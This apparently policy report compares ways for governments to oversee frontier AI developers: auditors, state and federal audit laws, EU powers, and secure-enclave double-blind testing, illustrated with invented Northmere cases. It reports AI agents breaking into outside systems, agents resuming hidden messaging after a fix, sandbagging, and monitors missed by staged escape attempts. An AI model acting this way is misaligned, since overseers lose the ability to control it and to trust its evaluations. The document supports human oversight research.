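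The examiners had noticed a weakness much earlier, in December 2010, when they told the Chief Investment Office to document its investment decisions properly, but they didn't make sure that it did. At Wells Fargo, OCC examiners knew by January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming their sales targets. According to the OCC's own 2017 review, there was no sign that they had investigated the cause. The bank's employees went on to open perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission before the scandal became public in 2016.

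Full access therefore does not guarantee that anyone will look in the right place or insist on an answer. The banks' examiners had more power than any AI auditor has, and both failures began with a warning that nobody followed up. Governments that send officials into AI companies should record every unresolved finding and set a date by which someone more senior must deal with it. They should also limit how long each official stays at a company. After senior bank examiners leave the job, US law already bars them for a year from working for a bank they examined.

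### The Huawei evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, is the closest of the three to an embedded AI auditor. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened it in November 2010 under an arrangement with the British government, so that specialists could look for flaws in equipment used in British phone networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who held British security clearances. They reported flaws to Huawei, the phone companies and British cybersecurity officials.

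In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei's own employees were doing the checking. The government responded by setting up an oversight board with a chair from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Every year the board published a report and had an outside accounting firm check the centre's independence.

The centre was good at finding flaws. In 2018 it told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the board's March 2019 report. In one product, staff found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. An engineer fixing an OpenSSL flaw in that product could easily miss a copy.

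The centre was less successful at confirming that the code it had read matched the software phone companies were running, because Huawei's process for turning source code into a finished program didn't reliably give the same result twice. Largely for this reason, the board gave only limited assurance. An AI auditor faces the same problem if Northmere shows it version 1127 of N4 and then releases version 1131 with different safeguards. The auditor should record a hash of the version it examined, and the company should have to prove that the released model matches.

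The centre could not force Huawei to change how it wrote software, and the 2019 report noted no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier. Huawei cooperated because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. When ministers banned new Huawei 5G equipment in July 2020, they cited new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply as the immediate reason, rather than the centre's findings.

### Powers that AI auditors lack

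The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic have only the access that their contracts give them. They can't make a cloud provider hand over computing records that would show whether a list of test runs is complete, although a skilled person reviewing a bank could get comparable help from the bank's suppliers. They also can't question an executive under oath, and no regulator can fine the company for refusing them something.

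The British and American financial regulators could act, within their remit, on what they learned, and the Huawei centre was backed by a government that controlled access to a market. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has no such power, so an AI auditor in the United States would do better to send an alarming finding to an agency with some power over the danger, or to the people it could harm.

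### What the White House accord requires

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House in September 2026. The accord has four points, covering internal controls, outside audits and review by a board committee. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start.

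The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan lists them, citing a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

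None of these commitments requires anyone to send the auditor's findings to a government. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, show the report to its board committee the following summer, tell officials nothing and still meet every deadline. The accord therefore requires less than the weakest arrangement in the table, in which the company forwards a report.

The order of the deadlines causes another problem. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no standards to audit against. The company may then ask the auditor to help write them, which would leave the auditor checking its own work. It would be better for one outside firm to advise on the standards and another to check whether the company meets them.

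The task force could fix much of this without a new law. It could ask each company to name its auditor, publish the questions the audit will cover, and have the auditor send its report to a named office when the company gets it. The choice of office matters because the task force is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A company might hesitate to send a list of its weaknesses to an intelligence chief who may also want to use its models.

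### What California's audit laws require

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires auditors to send their findings to the state. One of them, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary status for expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. Developers don't have to hire one. Each organization must send the Government Operations Agency and the legislature a yearly report on its standards, its methods and any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, but the report doesn't have to include what the organization found at any company.

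CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers audits of the systems a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must give the company a report that gives the results, suggests remedies and describes anything within the scope that the auditor could not assess. Officials would benefit from reading such a report, but only the company receives it. The auditor must keep the report for ten years. The agency can ask for information when it investigates an auditor for misconduct, so the state might eventually see some findings.

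Earlier drafts of AB 1405 were stricter on confidentiality and jobs. According to the California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 version, the bill would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information, except in cases such as answering an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator. The signed law has neither the ban nor the exceptions, so whether an auditor may answer such an inquiry depends on the contract. That 2025 version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they work on the audit, which is much weaker than the rule for senior bank examiners.

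The law also protects the auditor's employees if they tell the attorney general that the auditor is breaking its rules. That protection doesn't cover an employee who reports that the audited company's model is dangerous.

SB 813 gives companies one reason to get an audit anyway, because an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A court could therefore see an audit report before any safety official does, and the company would have little reason to volunteer an unfavourable one.

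Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the state to move faster, though the earlier deadlines don't change who receives the reports. The state must publish its criteria for expert auditors by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

New proposals in California might get auditors' findings to the government. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) recommends mandatory independent testing and verification while companies train, develop and deploy models, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to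 companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing about the "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, which state assignment would ease.

These are recommendations, and California's legislators were not due back until 7 December. If they write a bill, it should specify who receives the auditor's full report, because even a state-assigned auditor could end up reporting only to the company. They should also reconsider a proposed surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing. The surcharge would do little harm if every large developer had to buy an audit, but it would discourage voluntary audits.

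### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would create two kinds of audit. In one, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. The developer would have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send the same redacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to the attorney general.

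The bill is inconsistent about whether the government would also get the full report. The audit provisions give the two officials access on request, but only to a redacted version. A later provision requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Together, these provisions probably give the Under Secretary the full report but give only the redacted version to the attorney general, who would have to sue the company. A company's lawyers could argue that the specific rule for audits overrides the general rule, so Congress should settle which rule applies before passing the bill.

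Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuous assessment by a licensed verifier. The developer would choose from verifiers that the government had licensed and found to be independent of the AI industry. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A senior person at the verifier would certify that the report left out nothing material, and the report would have to describe any limits on access.

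Officials could demand the full report and its supporting materials, and order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding. The developer could redact the public version for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but would have to explain its redactions. If an official thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would review it within 30 days. The reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

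This would be a big improvement on the contracts of 2026, but it might not get the urgent finding at Northmere to the government quickly. The verifier would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is the same as California's, so a visit to one utility's login page might not qualify. The verifier would still have to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it had made no such finding, CISA might not learn of the visit from the verifier for months.

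Both deadlines start when the verifier makes its decision, not when the problem is discovered, so a verifier could take three weeks to decide and still meet them. The bill could fix this by requiring a short notice within 24 hours of any evidence that a model has reached an outside system without permission, before anyone decides how serious the incident is.

Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over harm from a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would take on the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But a verifier that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be credible.

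None of this is law. Duball wrote at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Even if the bill passed, very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government licensed the first available one.

### Experts appointed under Article 92

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer complies when the documents it has requested are not enough. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

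Because the experts work for the Commission, the developer does not get a copy of their findings to edit before officials see them, and the experts do not need an exception in a non-disclosure agreement to report an urgent finding. The Commission can question them at any time.

Article 92 covers evaluations of models but doesn't mention entering a company's offices or interviewing its staff, so it is better suited to finding out whether N4 can break into a utility than whether only 12 people had access to the model. To answer the second question, the Commission would mostly depend on documents it requests from the developer. The Commission's experts must also be independent of every AI developer, which is sensible but may exclude many of the people with recent experience working for one.

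Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to include available reports from outside evaluators in the model reports they send to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive NDA could therefore keep an evaluator's report out of the model report. The Commission can use its own powers to request the missing report, but only if it knows the report exists.

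| Rule | What an auditor's work sends to a government | Who sends it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Nothing in the published commitments | Nobody | Voluntary |
| SB 813 | A yearly account of methods, funding and governance, without findings | The auditor | Law, with criteria due by May 2027 |
| AB 1405 | Registration details. The audit report goes to the company | The auditor | Law, with registration compulsory from January 2029 |
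| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | A redacted report, and probably the full one | The developer | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The full report at least every six months, and urgent warnings | The verifier | Bill |
| Article 92 | The results of an evaluation that the Commission orders | The appointed experts | Law, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Available outside reports, subject to confidentiality | The developer | Voluntary |

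### What officials can infer from each kind of document

An official may receive a bare attestation, a summary that states its limits, or a full report. A sentence such as "we found no unauthorised access" means something different in each.

An attestation shows that a named person was willing to sign a statement. It is most useful for a precise fact that the signer must know and someone could later check, such as "Northmere gave no outside company a copy of N4's weights". It is least useful for a judgement such as "our controls are effective", because a person can sign that sincerely and be wrong.

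When an AI attestation arrives with an auditor's name on it, officials should ask whether the auditor tested its claims or only read them. British annual reports can leave this unclear. Since January 2026, the boards of companies that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code have had to declare whether their most important controls work. Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements* points out that the company's auditor doesn't have to audit this declaration, only to read it and consider whether it contradicts the accounts or anything learned during the audit. A reader who sees the declaration and the auditor's signature in the same report could easily assume that the auditor had tested the controls.

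An example with invented numbers shows how much each document should change an official's mind. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20% chance that Northmere's systems have a serious fault. If there is no fault, the company will always sign an attestation that says so. If there is a fault, it will still sign 60% of the time, usually because nobody there has noticed. After receiving the attestation, the official should lower the estimate to 13% (0.12 divided by 0.12 + 0.80).

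Suppose an independent auditor examines everything, would find a fault 80% of the time if there were one, and reports none. The chance of a fault falls to about 5% (0.04 divided by 0.84). If the auditor could examine only half of the systems, and a fault is equally likely to be in either half, a clean result leaves the chance at 13%, no better than the attestation.

The summary is still more useful than the attestation if it states which half the auditor examined. More than four-fifths of the remaining risk is in the other half, so the official knows where to send the next inspector. If the company removes the statement of limits, the official may mistake the result for that of a full audit and believe the risk is 5% when it is 13%.

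A full report lets the official judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. For example, an auditor might call the monitoring "adequate" after it caught 31 of 50 staged escape attempts. An official who has to protect water utilities might disagree, but would not see the test result if the summary gave only the conclusion. Full reports also let an agency compare developers, if their auditors measured the same thing.

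Even a full report depends on the records the auditor saw. An official with the power to ask for evidence should pick two or three findings, at least one of them favourable, and trace each back to the transcripts or logs behind it. If the auditor can't produce those records, the official should give the rest of the report less weight. The official should also ask the auditor, without the company present, which conclusion they are least sure of and what they would have examined with another month.

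## Testing a model without revealing it or the test questions

An official who doubts an auditor's report may want to test the model directly, ideally with questions its developer has never seen. But testing through the developer's normal interface gives the developer every question as readable text. The developer can promise not to keep a copy, but officials cannot easily check, and a copy kept by accident could end up in the next model's training data.

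Leaked questions can ruin a test without anyone noticing. Suppose a government has 200 secret questions about weapons, and N4, a model from the fictional developer Northmere, gives dangerous help on 30% of them. If 100 questions leak and Northmere trains N4 to refuse those, the measured rate falls to 15%, although N4 is no safer on other questions. The questions can also be dangerous themselves. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that publishing a detailed test of cyberattack skills could give attackers a roadmap.

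The developer could instead send the model to the government, but then someone could steal the government's copy. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just so it could keep its test questions secret.

In a double-blind evaluation, the test runs in a place where neither side can see what the other has supplied. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first one on a commercial model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

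### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed section of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops, so even the company that runs the machine can't read the contents while a program is running. Hardware attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, that identifies the software in the enclave. Unlike an attestation from a company executive, it comes with evidence that outsiders can check.

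As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software, and the chip signs the hashes using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Before sending any data, a user requests the signed hashes and compares them with the ones they expect. The request includes a random number that the chip must also sign, which proves that the response isn't an old one.

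To know which hashes to expect, users must build an identical copy of the software from published source code, or trust someone who has. Otherwise the hash shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. Someone also has to read the source code, because *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that attestation proves which code the enclave loaded, not that the code is correct. A program with a deliberate back door can still get a valid attestation.

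Chip makers designed enclaves to protect a customer from a cloud company, but two parties who distrust each other can share one if both approve the program it runs. For example, two millionaires could find out who is richer with a program that compares their bank balances, reports whose is larger and then deletes both figures. Each would check the program before sending in a balance.

An AI test is harder because both sides also have secret code. The developer's software for running the model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading method. Each side can therefore redact parts of its code, provided those parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave. A software tool checks that the redacted parts comply, so an evaluator can approve the developer's code without seeing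 them.

### The August 2026 pilot

Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and ran the enclave on its own cloud. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed them, and they covered subjects such as biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit institute led by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. OpenMined, another nonprofit, provided PySyft, the software the two sides use to submit and approve code.

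Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers its questions and grading code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special privilege.
3. Each side requests the signed hashes and checks them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to work with.
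5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with any secret parts of the code redacted.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, sees confirmation that the redacted parts keep to the approved list, and gives its approval.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they chose beforehand.

According to MINT Research, only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe Gemini is. AVERI took no payment, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

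Feedback to the developer can reveal some of what the enclave protects. If a government tells Northmere that N4 answered a question about a particular nerve agent, Northmere learns what the question was about. Officials could report only a score for each broad subject, but that would give engineers little help in fixing the fault. Before the test, the two sides should agree on how much detail the developer will get.

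### Where AVERI had to trust Google

The largest gap was that the enclave ran some of Google's own code, which AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI knowingly accepted the gap. Google's software communicated with the rest of the test through a local connection inside the machine, which should have reduced the risk of a leak, but AVERI couldn't confirm from the code that the software had no other way to send data out.

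AVERI also relied on Google for the attestation. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. But nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Google also had physical control of the machine. Asad and colleagues explain that enclaves protect against a cloud company's software and administrators, but users still have to trust whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically. SecurityWeek describes one such attack, TEE.fail, in which researchers used a device called an interposer to capture data from a computer's memory. It works against Intel TDX, the enclave technology in the pilot, and defeats the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs). Intel and AMD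 replied that their products aren't meant to withstand attackers with physical access.

There is no evidence that Google tried to see the questions, and doing so would have risked its reputation over an unpublished result for a small, year-old model. But users of an enclave have to believe that the cloud company has no strong reason to act against them, and here the cloud company owned the model being tested. The arrangement would therefore be a poor precedent for a test that could delay a profitable release.

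An earlier trial, in 2024, used a more neutral host, Microsoft's cloud. OpenMined worked on it with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, and Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation. But *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the trial used stand-ins for the secrets. The model was GPT-2, which is old and public, and the test data was five rows of a public biology dataset. The obvious next trial would put real secrets on a neutral host.

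### Speed and cost

Enclaves slow computing only slightly. Trask and Messing report an overhead below 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements of its chip rather than on the pilot. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that an enclave increased the wait for the first word of an answer by about 9% when a small model handled one request at a time.

Examining the inside of a model adds more overhead. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, reports an experiment by the think tank Pour Demain on an open model with about 744 billion parameters. The overhead was 33% to 38% with tools attached to study the model's internal workings. A government could easily accept that for a test of a few thousand questions.

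Legal agreements and code review take much longer than the computing. In the 2024 trial, the participants needed 28 minutes to write, approve and run a tiny test, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of that. The 2026 report doesn't give the total cost or staff time, but it identifies this human coordination as the main bottleneck.

### Questions the method can and can't answer

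| Question about N4 | Can a double-blind test answer it? | What else officials would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often does it give dangerous answers to 200 secret questions? | Yes | Nothing, if they trust the host and the code |
| Could a determined user get more out of it? | Only partly | Testers who can change their approach as they learn |
| Did it do badly on purpose? | Not from the score alone | A look at its internal workings |
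| Is it the model that customers use? | No | Proof that links the tested model to the public service |
| Do only 12 people have access to it? | No | Access logs |
| Why did it reach a real water utility's login page? | No | Transcripts and interviews |

Keeping test questions secret doesn't guarantee that they test a model well. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. Testers also can't adapt a fixed test when they find something unexpected, so such a test would probably have missed the combined attack that CAISI found on ChatGPT Agent.

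Secrecy also doesn't help if a model recognises that it is taking a test and hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones. Pour Demain's experiment used a tool from the same institute to examine a model's internal workings inside an enclave, which suggests that evaluators could look for signs of sandbagging there.

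It is harder to show that the tested model is the one in use. Attestation identified the software in the pilot's enclave, but AVERI still had to take Google's word that the weights were those of the public Gemini model. An evaluator could send a few hundred non-secret questions to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. This would catch a crude substitution but not a subtle one, and filters on the public service could also make the answers differ.

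Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose a stronger check in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The enclave hashes the model during the test and publishes the hash with the result. Customers' requests later go to another enclave, which refuses to load a model with a different hash and signs each answer as proof. The researchers' prototype ran a small model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on a GPU without an enclave. They expect suitable GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times the normal cost. Even so, a developer would have to serve all its customers from enclaves, which demands far more than taking part in one test.

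Questions about staff and incidents have to be answered from company records rather than by testing the model. *Auditor in a box* (2026) proposes putting an open-source language model in an enclave so that an outside auditor could repeatedly check a company's internal practice. This could suit a narrow question, such as whether a thirteenth person had used N4. But the auditor couldn't tell from the enclave whether the company had supplied all its logs.

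### What a government would need

Singapore's institute has shown that a government can use the method today if the model is small, the questions are fixed and the developer is willing to help. The United States is at an earlier stage. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to research such methods, and that the research should inform voluntary standards.

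Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on a single GPU and Pour Demain's model on eight, but the largest frontier models need many machines connected by encrypted links. The pilot's developers describe supporting such a setup as their next milestone. The 2024 trial's report warned that in a large cluster, even the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model.

Tests of agents would also be hard to move into an enclave. To repeat the water-utility test, officials would have to put the whole simulated network inside the enclave, since N4 must not connect to anything outside. Trask and Messing speculate that an enclave could also stop a model that tampered with its test software, because the hash would no longer match. But in AMD's version, the chip measures the software only at the start, so catching a later change would need extra monitoring.

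Officials are unlikely to put classified questions on a developer's own cloud. If the government bought the machines, the developer would have to trust it not to open the hardware and extract the weights. A better host would be an organisation that both sides accept, such as a federally funded research centre. Each side would be allowed to inspect the machine and monitor it during the test.

The government would find it harder to get the right staff than to rent suitable GPUs. It would need engineers who can read the developer's code, rebuild the enclave's software and verify the attestation without relying on the developer. It would also need experts to grade the answers and write new questions, because even a well-kept set goes out of date.

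The developer must itself rewrite the software that runs its model so that an evaluator can check all of it, because this is the one job the government can't buy elsewhere. Google found this too large for the pilot. A developer may see little reason to spend months on it for a single test, but much of the work should carry over to later models. Governments could therefore require it by a deadline in their testing agreements. Demand for secure audits is likely to grow. MINT Research notes that from January 2028 Illinois will require frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits. AVERI observes that such laws call for security and privacy but give little detail on how to achieve them.

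## Choosing between the routes and combining them

A double-blind test can show how often a model gives dangerous answers, but it can't show whether a recent break-in is over or whether a company's summary left something out. When a new problem comes up, officials have to choose quickly among the secure channel, an on-site auditor and a test, and for serious problems they usually need more than one.

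### Five questions

Officials should start with urgency, because they can't make up lost time later.

1. Must officials act within days? If so, the company should send a short alert through the secure channel at once, and the other questions decide only what happens next. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that OpenAI's agents did much of the work of breaking into Hugging Face within 13 hours. Outside reviewers arrived 16 days after the attack ended.
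2. Do they need raw evidence or a checked conclusion? An engineer who has to write a warning for water utilities needs to know which software the model got through. An official deciding whether to trust a developer's safeguards will learn more from a competent outsider's judgement than from a million log entries. Officials who can't name a decision that the raw evidence would change shouldn't ask for it.
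3. Can the material safely leave the company? Model weights, working attack code and details of live monitoring should normally stay there, so an official or auditor has to go to them. If the government's own test questions are secret too, the test belongs in an enclave.
4. Can the recipient understand and protect it? An office without a biologist may be able to borrow one. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, describes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which experts from several agencies can join CAISI's tests. If no agency has the right expertise or a safe place for the material, an auditor can examine it at the company and explain the result.
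5. Is the company's own account enough? It usually is if the company knows the facts, has little reason to shade them, and would soon be caught out by a mistake.

Even an honest company can be wrong about whether it has solved a problem. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal server that they were also using to leave one another messages. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It switched to a fresh server on 6 July, which it said erased the messages, and approved new experiments on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues found that by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. If OpenAI had reported to a government on 7 July, it could have truthfully described a fault and a repair, but someone else would have had to check whether the agents could still communicate.

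When a matter is urgent and the company's account is not enough, officials need an alert within a day and then an on-site check of the records behind it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law similarly, with companies disclosing their evidence and government bodies verifying it. But under the current law, the state office that receives the reports has no power to inspect anything.

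### The three methods compared

| | Secure channel | On-site auditor | Double-blind test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Hours, because the company only has to write down what it knows | Days to months, because the auditor has to negotiate access and read the records | Weeks or more the first time, because both sides must prepare and approve code. Faster for later models |
| Depth | Low at first, because the company selects the facts. Better if officials can ask questions | High, because the auditor can compare logs, bills, messages and interviews | High on a narrow subject, because the test covers only fixed questions |
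| Protection against leaks | Medium, because the government holds a second copy | Good for documents, which stay on site. Weaker for what the auditor remembers | Very good if both sides trust the host, because neither sees the other's secrets |
| Protection against omission | Weak, because officials can't see what the company left out | Fairly good if the auditor picks the sample and lists what they couldn't examine | Good for the model's answers, because the developer can't prepare for the questions. None for past events |
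| Independence | Low, because the company writes the account | Varies with who chooses and pays the auditor | Fairly high, because the evaluator writes and grades the questions. Lower if the developer owns the host |
| Cost | Low per report once the office exists | High, because each audit takes specialists weeks | Little for computing, but a lot of engineers' time |
| Power to compel | None, unless a law gives it to the recipient | None, unless a law or contract does. The auditor can only report a refusal | None, because the developer has to supply the model |

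The last row shows why combining all three methods still leaves a gap. A government can have an accurate alert, a thorough audit and an alarming test result, but no authority to stop the release. California's November proposals would combine independent testing with emergency shutdowns. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also widen incident reporting and require companies to develop verified ways to shut down their models.

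In the four invented cases below, Northmere has an agreed channel to a government intake office, where Omar Haddad is the duty officer. Northmere's contract with the auditor Ruth Lindqvist lets her report dangers to that office. Dana Reyes runs testing at Northmere.

### A dangerous capability two weeks before release

Northmere plans to release its model N5 on Monday 15 March 2027. At 16:00 on 1 March, Reyes's team finds that N5, with its safeguards off, can guide a beginner through a step in growing a dangerous virus. The step normally takes laboratory training. With the safeguards on, N5 refuses in all 40 attempts. Reyes sends a notice at 10:00 the next day. Haddad is not a biologist, so he passes the notice to Mei Tan at the health department within the hour.

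If Tan had only the notice, she would have to decide whether 40 refusals were enough. A double-blind test would suit the question, but Northmere has never prepared its software for an enclave and can't do it in two weeks. Government testers therefore send 300 secret questions through Northmere's ordinary interface and retire them afterwards. Retiring the questions is expensive but wise. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

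By 8 March the testers have dangerous answers to six questions, or 2%. At that rate, 40 attempts would produce no dangerous answer 45% of the time (0.98 to the power of 40). Northmere reported its result honestly, but 40 attempts were too few to prove much.

Meanwhile, Lindqvist spends three days reading the release plan and the safeguard settings. She learns that 200 university laboratories will get a version with a weaker filter. Reyes left this out of the notice because she was thinking of the public version, which was the only one the testers could access. But Lindqvist doesn't know enough virology to have written the testers' questions.

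On 10 March, Tan asks Northmere to repair the filter and hold back the university version. Northmere could refuse, but it agrees. It releases the public version on 22 March, a week late, after the testers have tried the repaired filter with new questions. It holds back the university version until Tan's department has checked the laboratories.

### An agent in an outside system

At 03:10 on Saturday 20 March, an N5 agent logs in to a hospital group's appointments server. Sam Ortiz, the engineer on call, sees an alert, stops the agent at 03:25 and phones the hospital at 04:00. At 05:30 he sends Haddad a four-sentence message saying that one agent was in the server for 15 minutes, that it doesn't seem to have opened patient records, and that he doesn't yet know the cause. By noon CISA has warned other hospitals that use the same software.

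An audit alone would have left those hospitals waiting for days. But with only Ortiz's notice, officials might have closed the case on Monday. Instead, Lindqvist arrives that morning, searches the month's agent logs for the hospital's address, and finds that three other agents had used the same password, starting on 11 March. The monitoring system had flagged the first of them, but an engineer had dismissed the alert as a test error.

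Similarly, Metz and Stone report that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack. A company can't report a warning that its staff have seen but not recognised as serious.

Lindqvist phones Haddad at 15:00 on Tuesday without waiting to write a report. The hospital extends its search from 15 minutes to nine days and discovers that an agent copied a staff list. On Wednesday CISA asks Northmere to keep its agents off the internet until a second engineer reviews every dismissed alert, and Northmere agrees. Nobody orders a double-blind test, because it would measure what N5 can do and officials need to know what the agents did.

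Northmere's prompt notice depends on its agreement with the office, because California's definition of a reportable incident would probably not cover this one. The definition may change, since the governor has asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

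### A claim that a model is properly monitored

On 5 April, Northmere reports in its quarterly summary that it monitors "all agent activity" by N6, an unreleased model that its staff already use. Nothing has gone wrong, so Haddad has time to ask what "all" means. Reyes replies on 8 April that it means every agent that staff start with the company's standard tools.

Her answer is accurate, but Haddad can't tell from it how many agents staff start in other ways. Lindqvist begins a three-week review on 12 April. She compares computing bills with monitoring records and finds that the records omit 6% of the agents' computing time, because a research team has been starting agents with its own script since January. She also stages 60 attempts to hide an action, and the monitors catch 38. Such gaps are realistic. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood found an exploit at OpenAI that could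 have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored.

Lindqvist's full findings would help an agent evade the monitors, so they stay at Northmere, where Haddad and a technical colleague read them on 3 May. The page sent through the channel contains the two results and a list of what Lindqvist couldn't examine. On 5 May the office asks Northmere to stop using the script until the monitors cover it and to repair the other weaknesses.

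Northmere reports a week later that it has done both. Lindqvist returns for two days and stages 60 new attempts, of which the monitors catch 53. On 21 May officials decide not to ask for a pause in N6's internal use. Without the return visit, they would have had to rely on Northmere's word about its repairs, as they still must rely on OpenAI's word about its own.

If the audit had reported only to Northmere, other developers would not have benefited. Because Haddad's office knows about the script, it can ask them, without naming Northmere, whether any of their teams start agents outside the standard tools.

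### An allegation that an earlier report was false

On Monday 7 June, a Northmere engineer named Jonas Weil tells Haddad that the company's December report on its model N4 was false. The report gave 7 successes in 60 attacks on a simulated water utility. Weil says testers made 85 attacks and left out 25, of which 14 succeeded.

Haddad could ask Northmere about this through the channel, but asking would warn the people Weil accuses and might reveal who complained. California's 2025 law protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That protection is most useful after a company has retaliated, so it is better if Northmere never learns Weil's name.

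The hash that Northmere sent in December doesn't settle the matter either, because the missing runs may never have been in the log.

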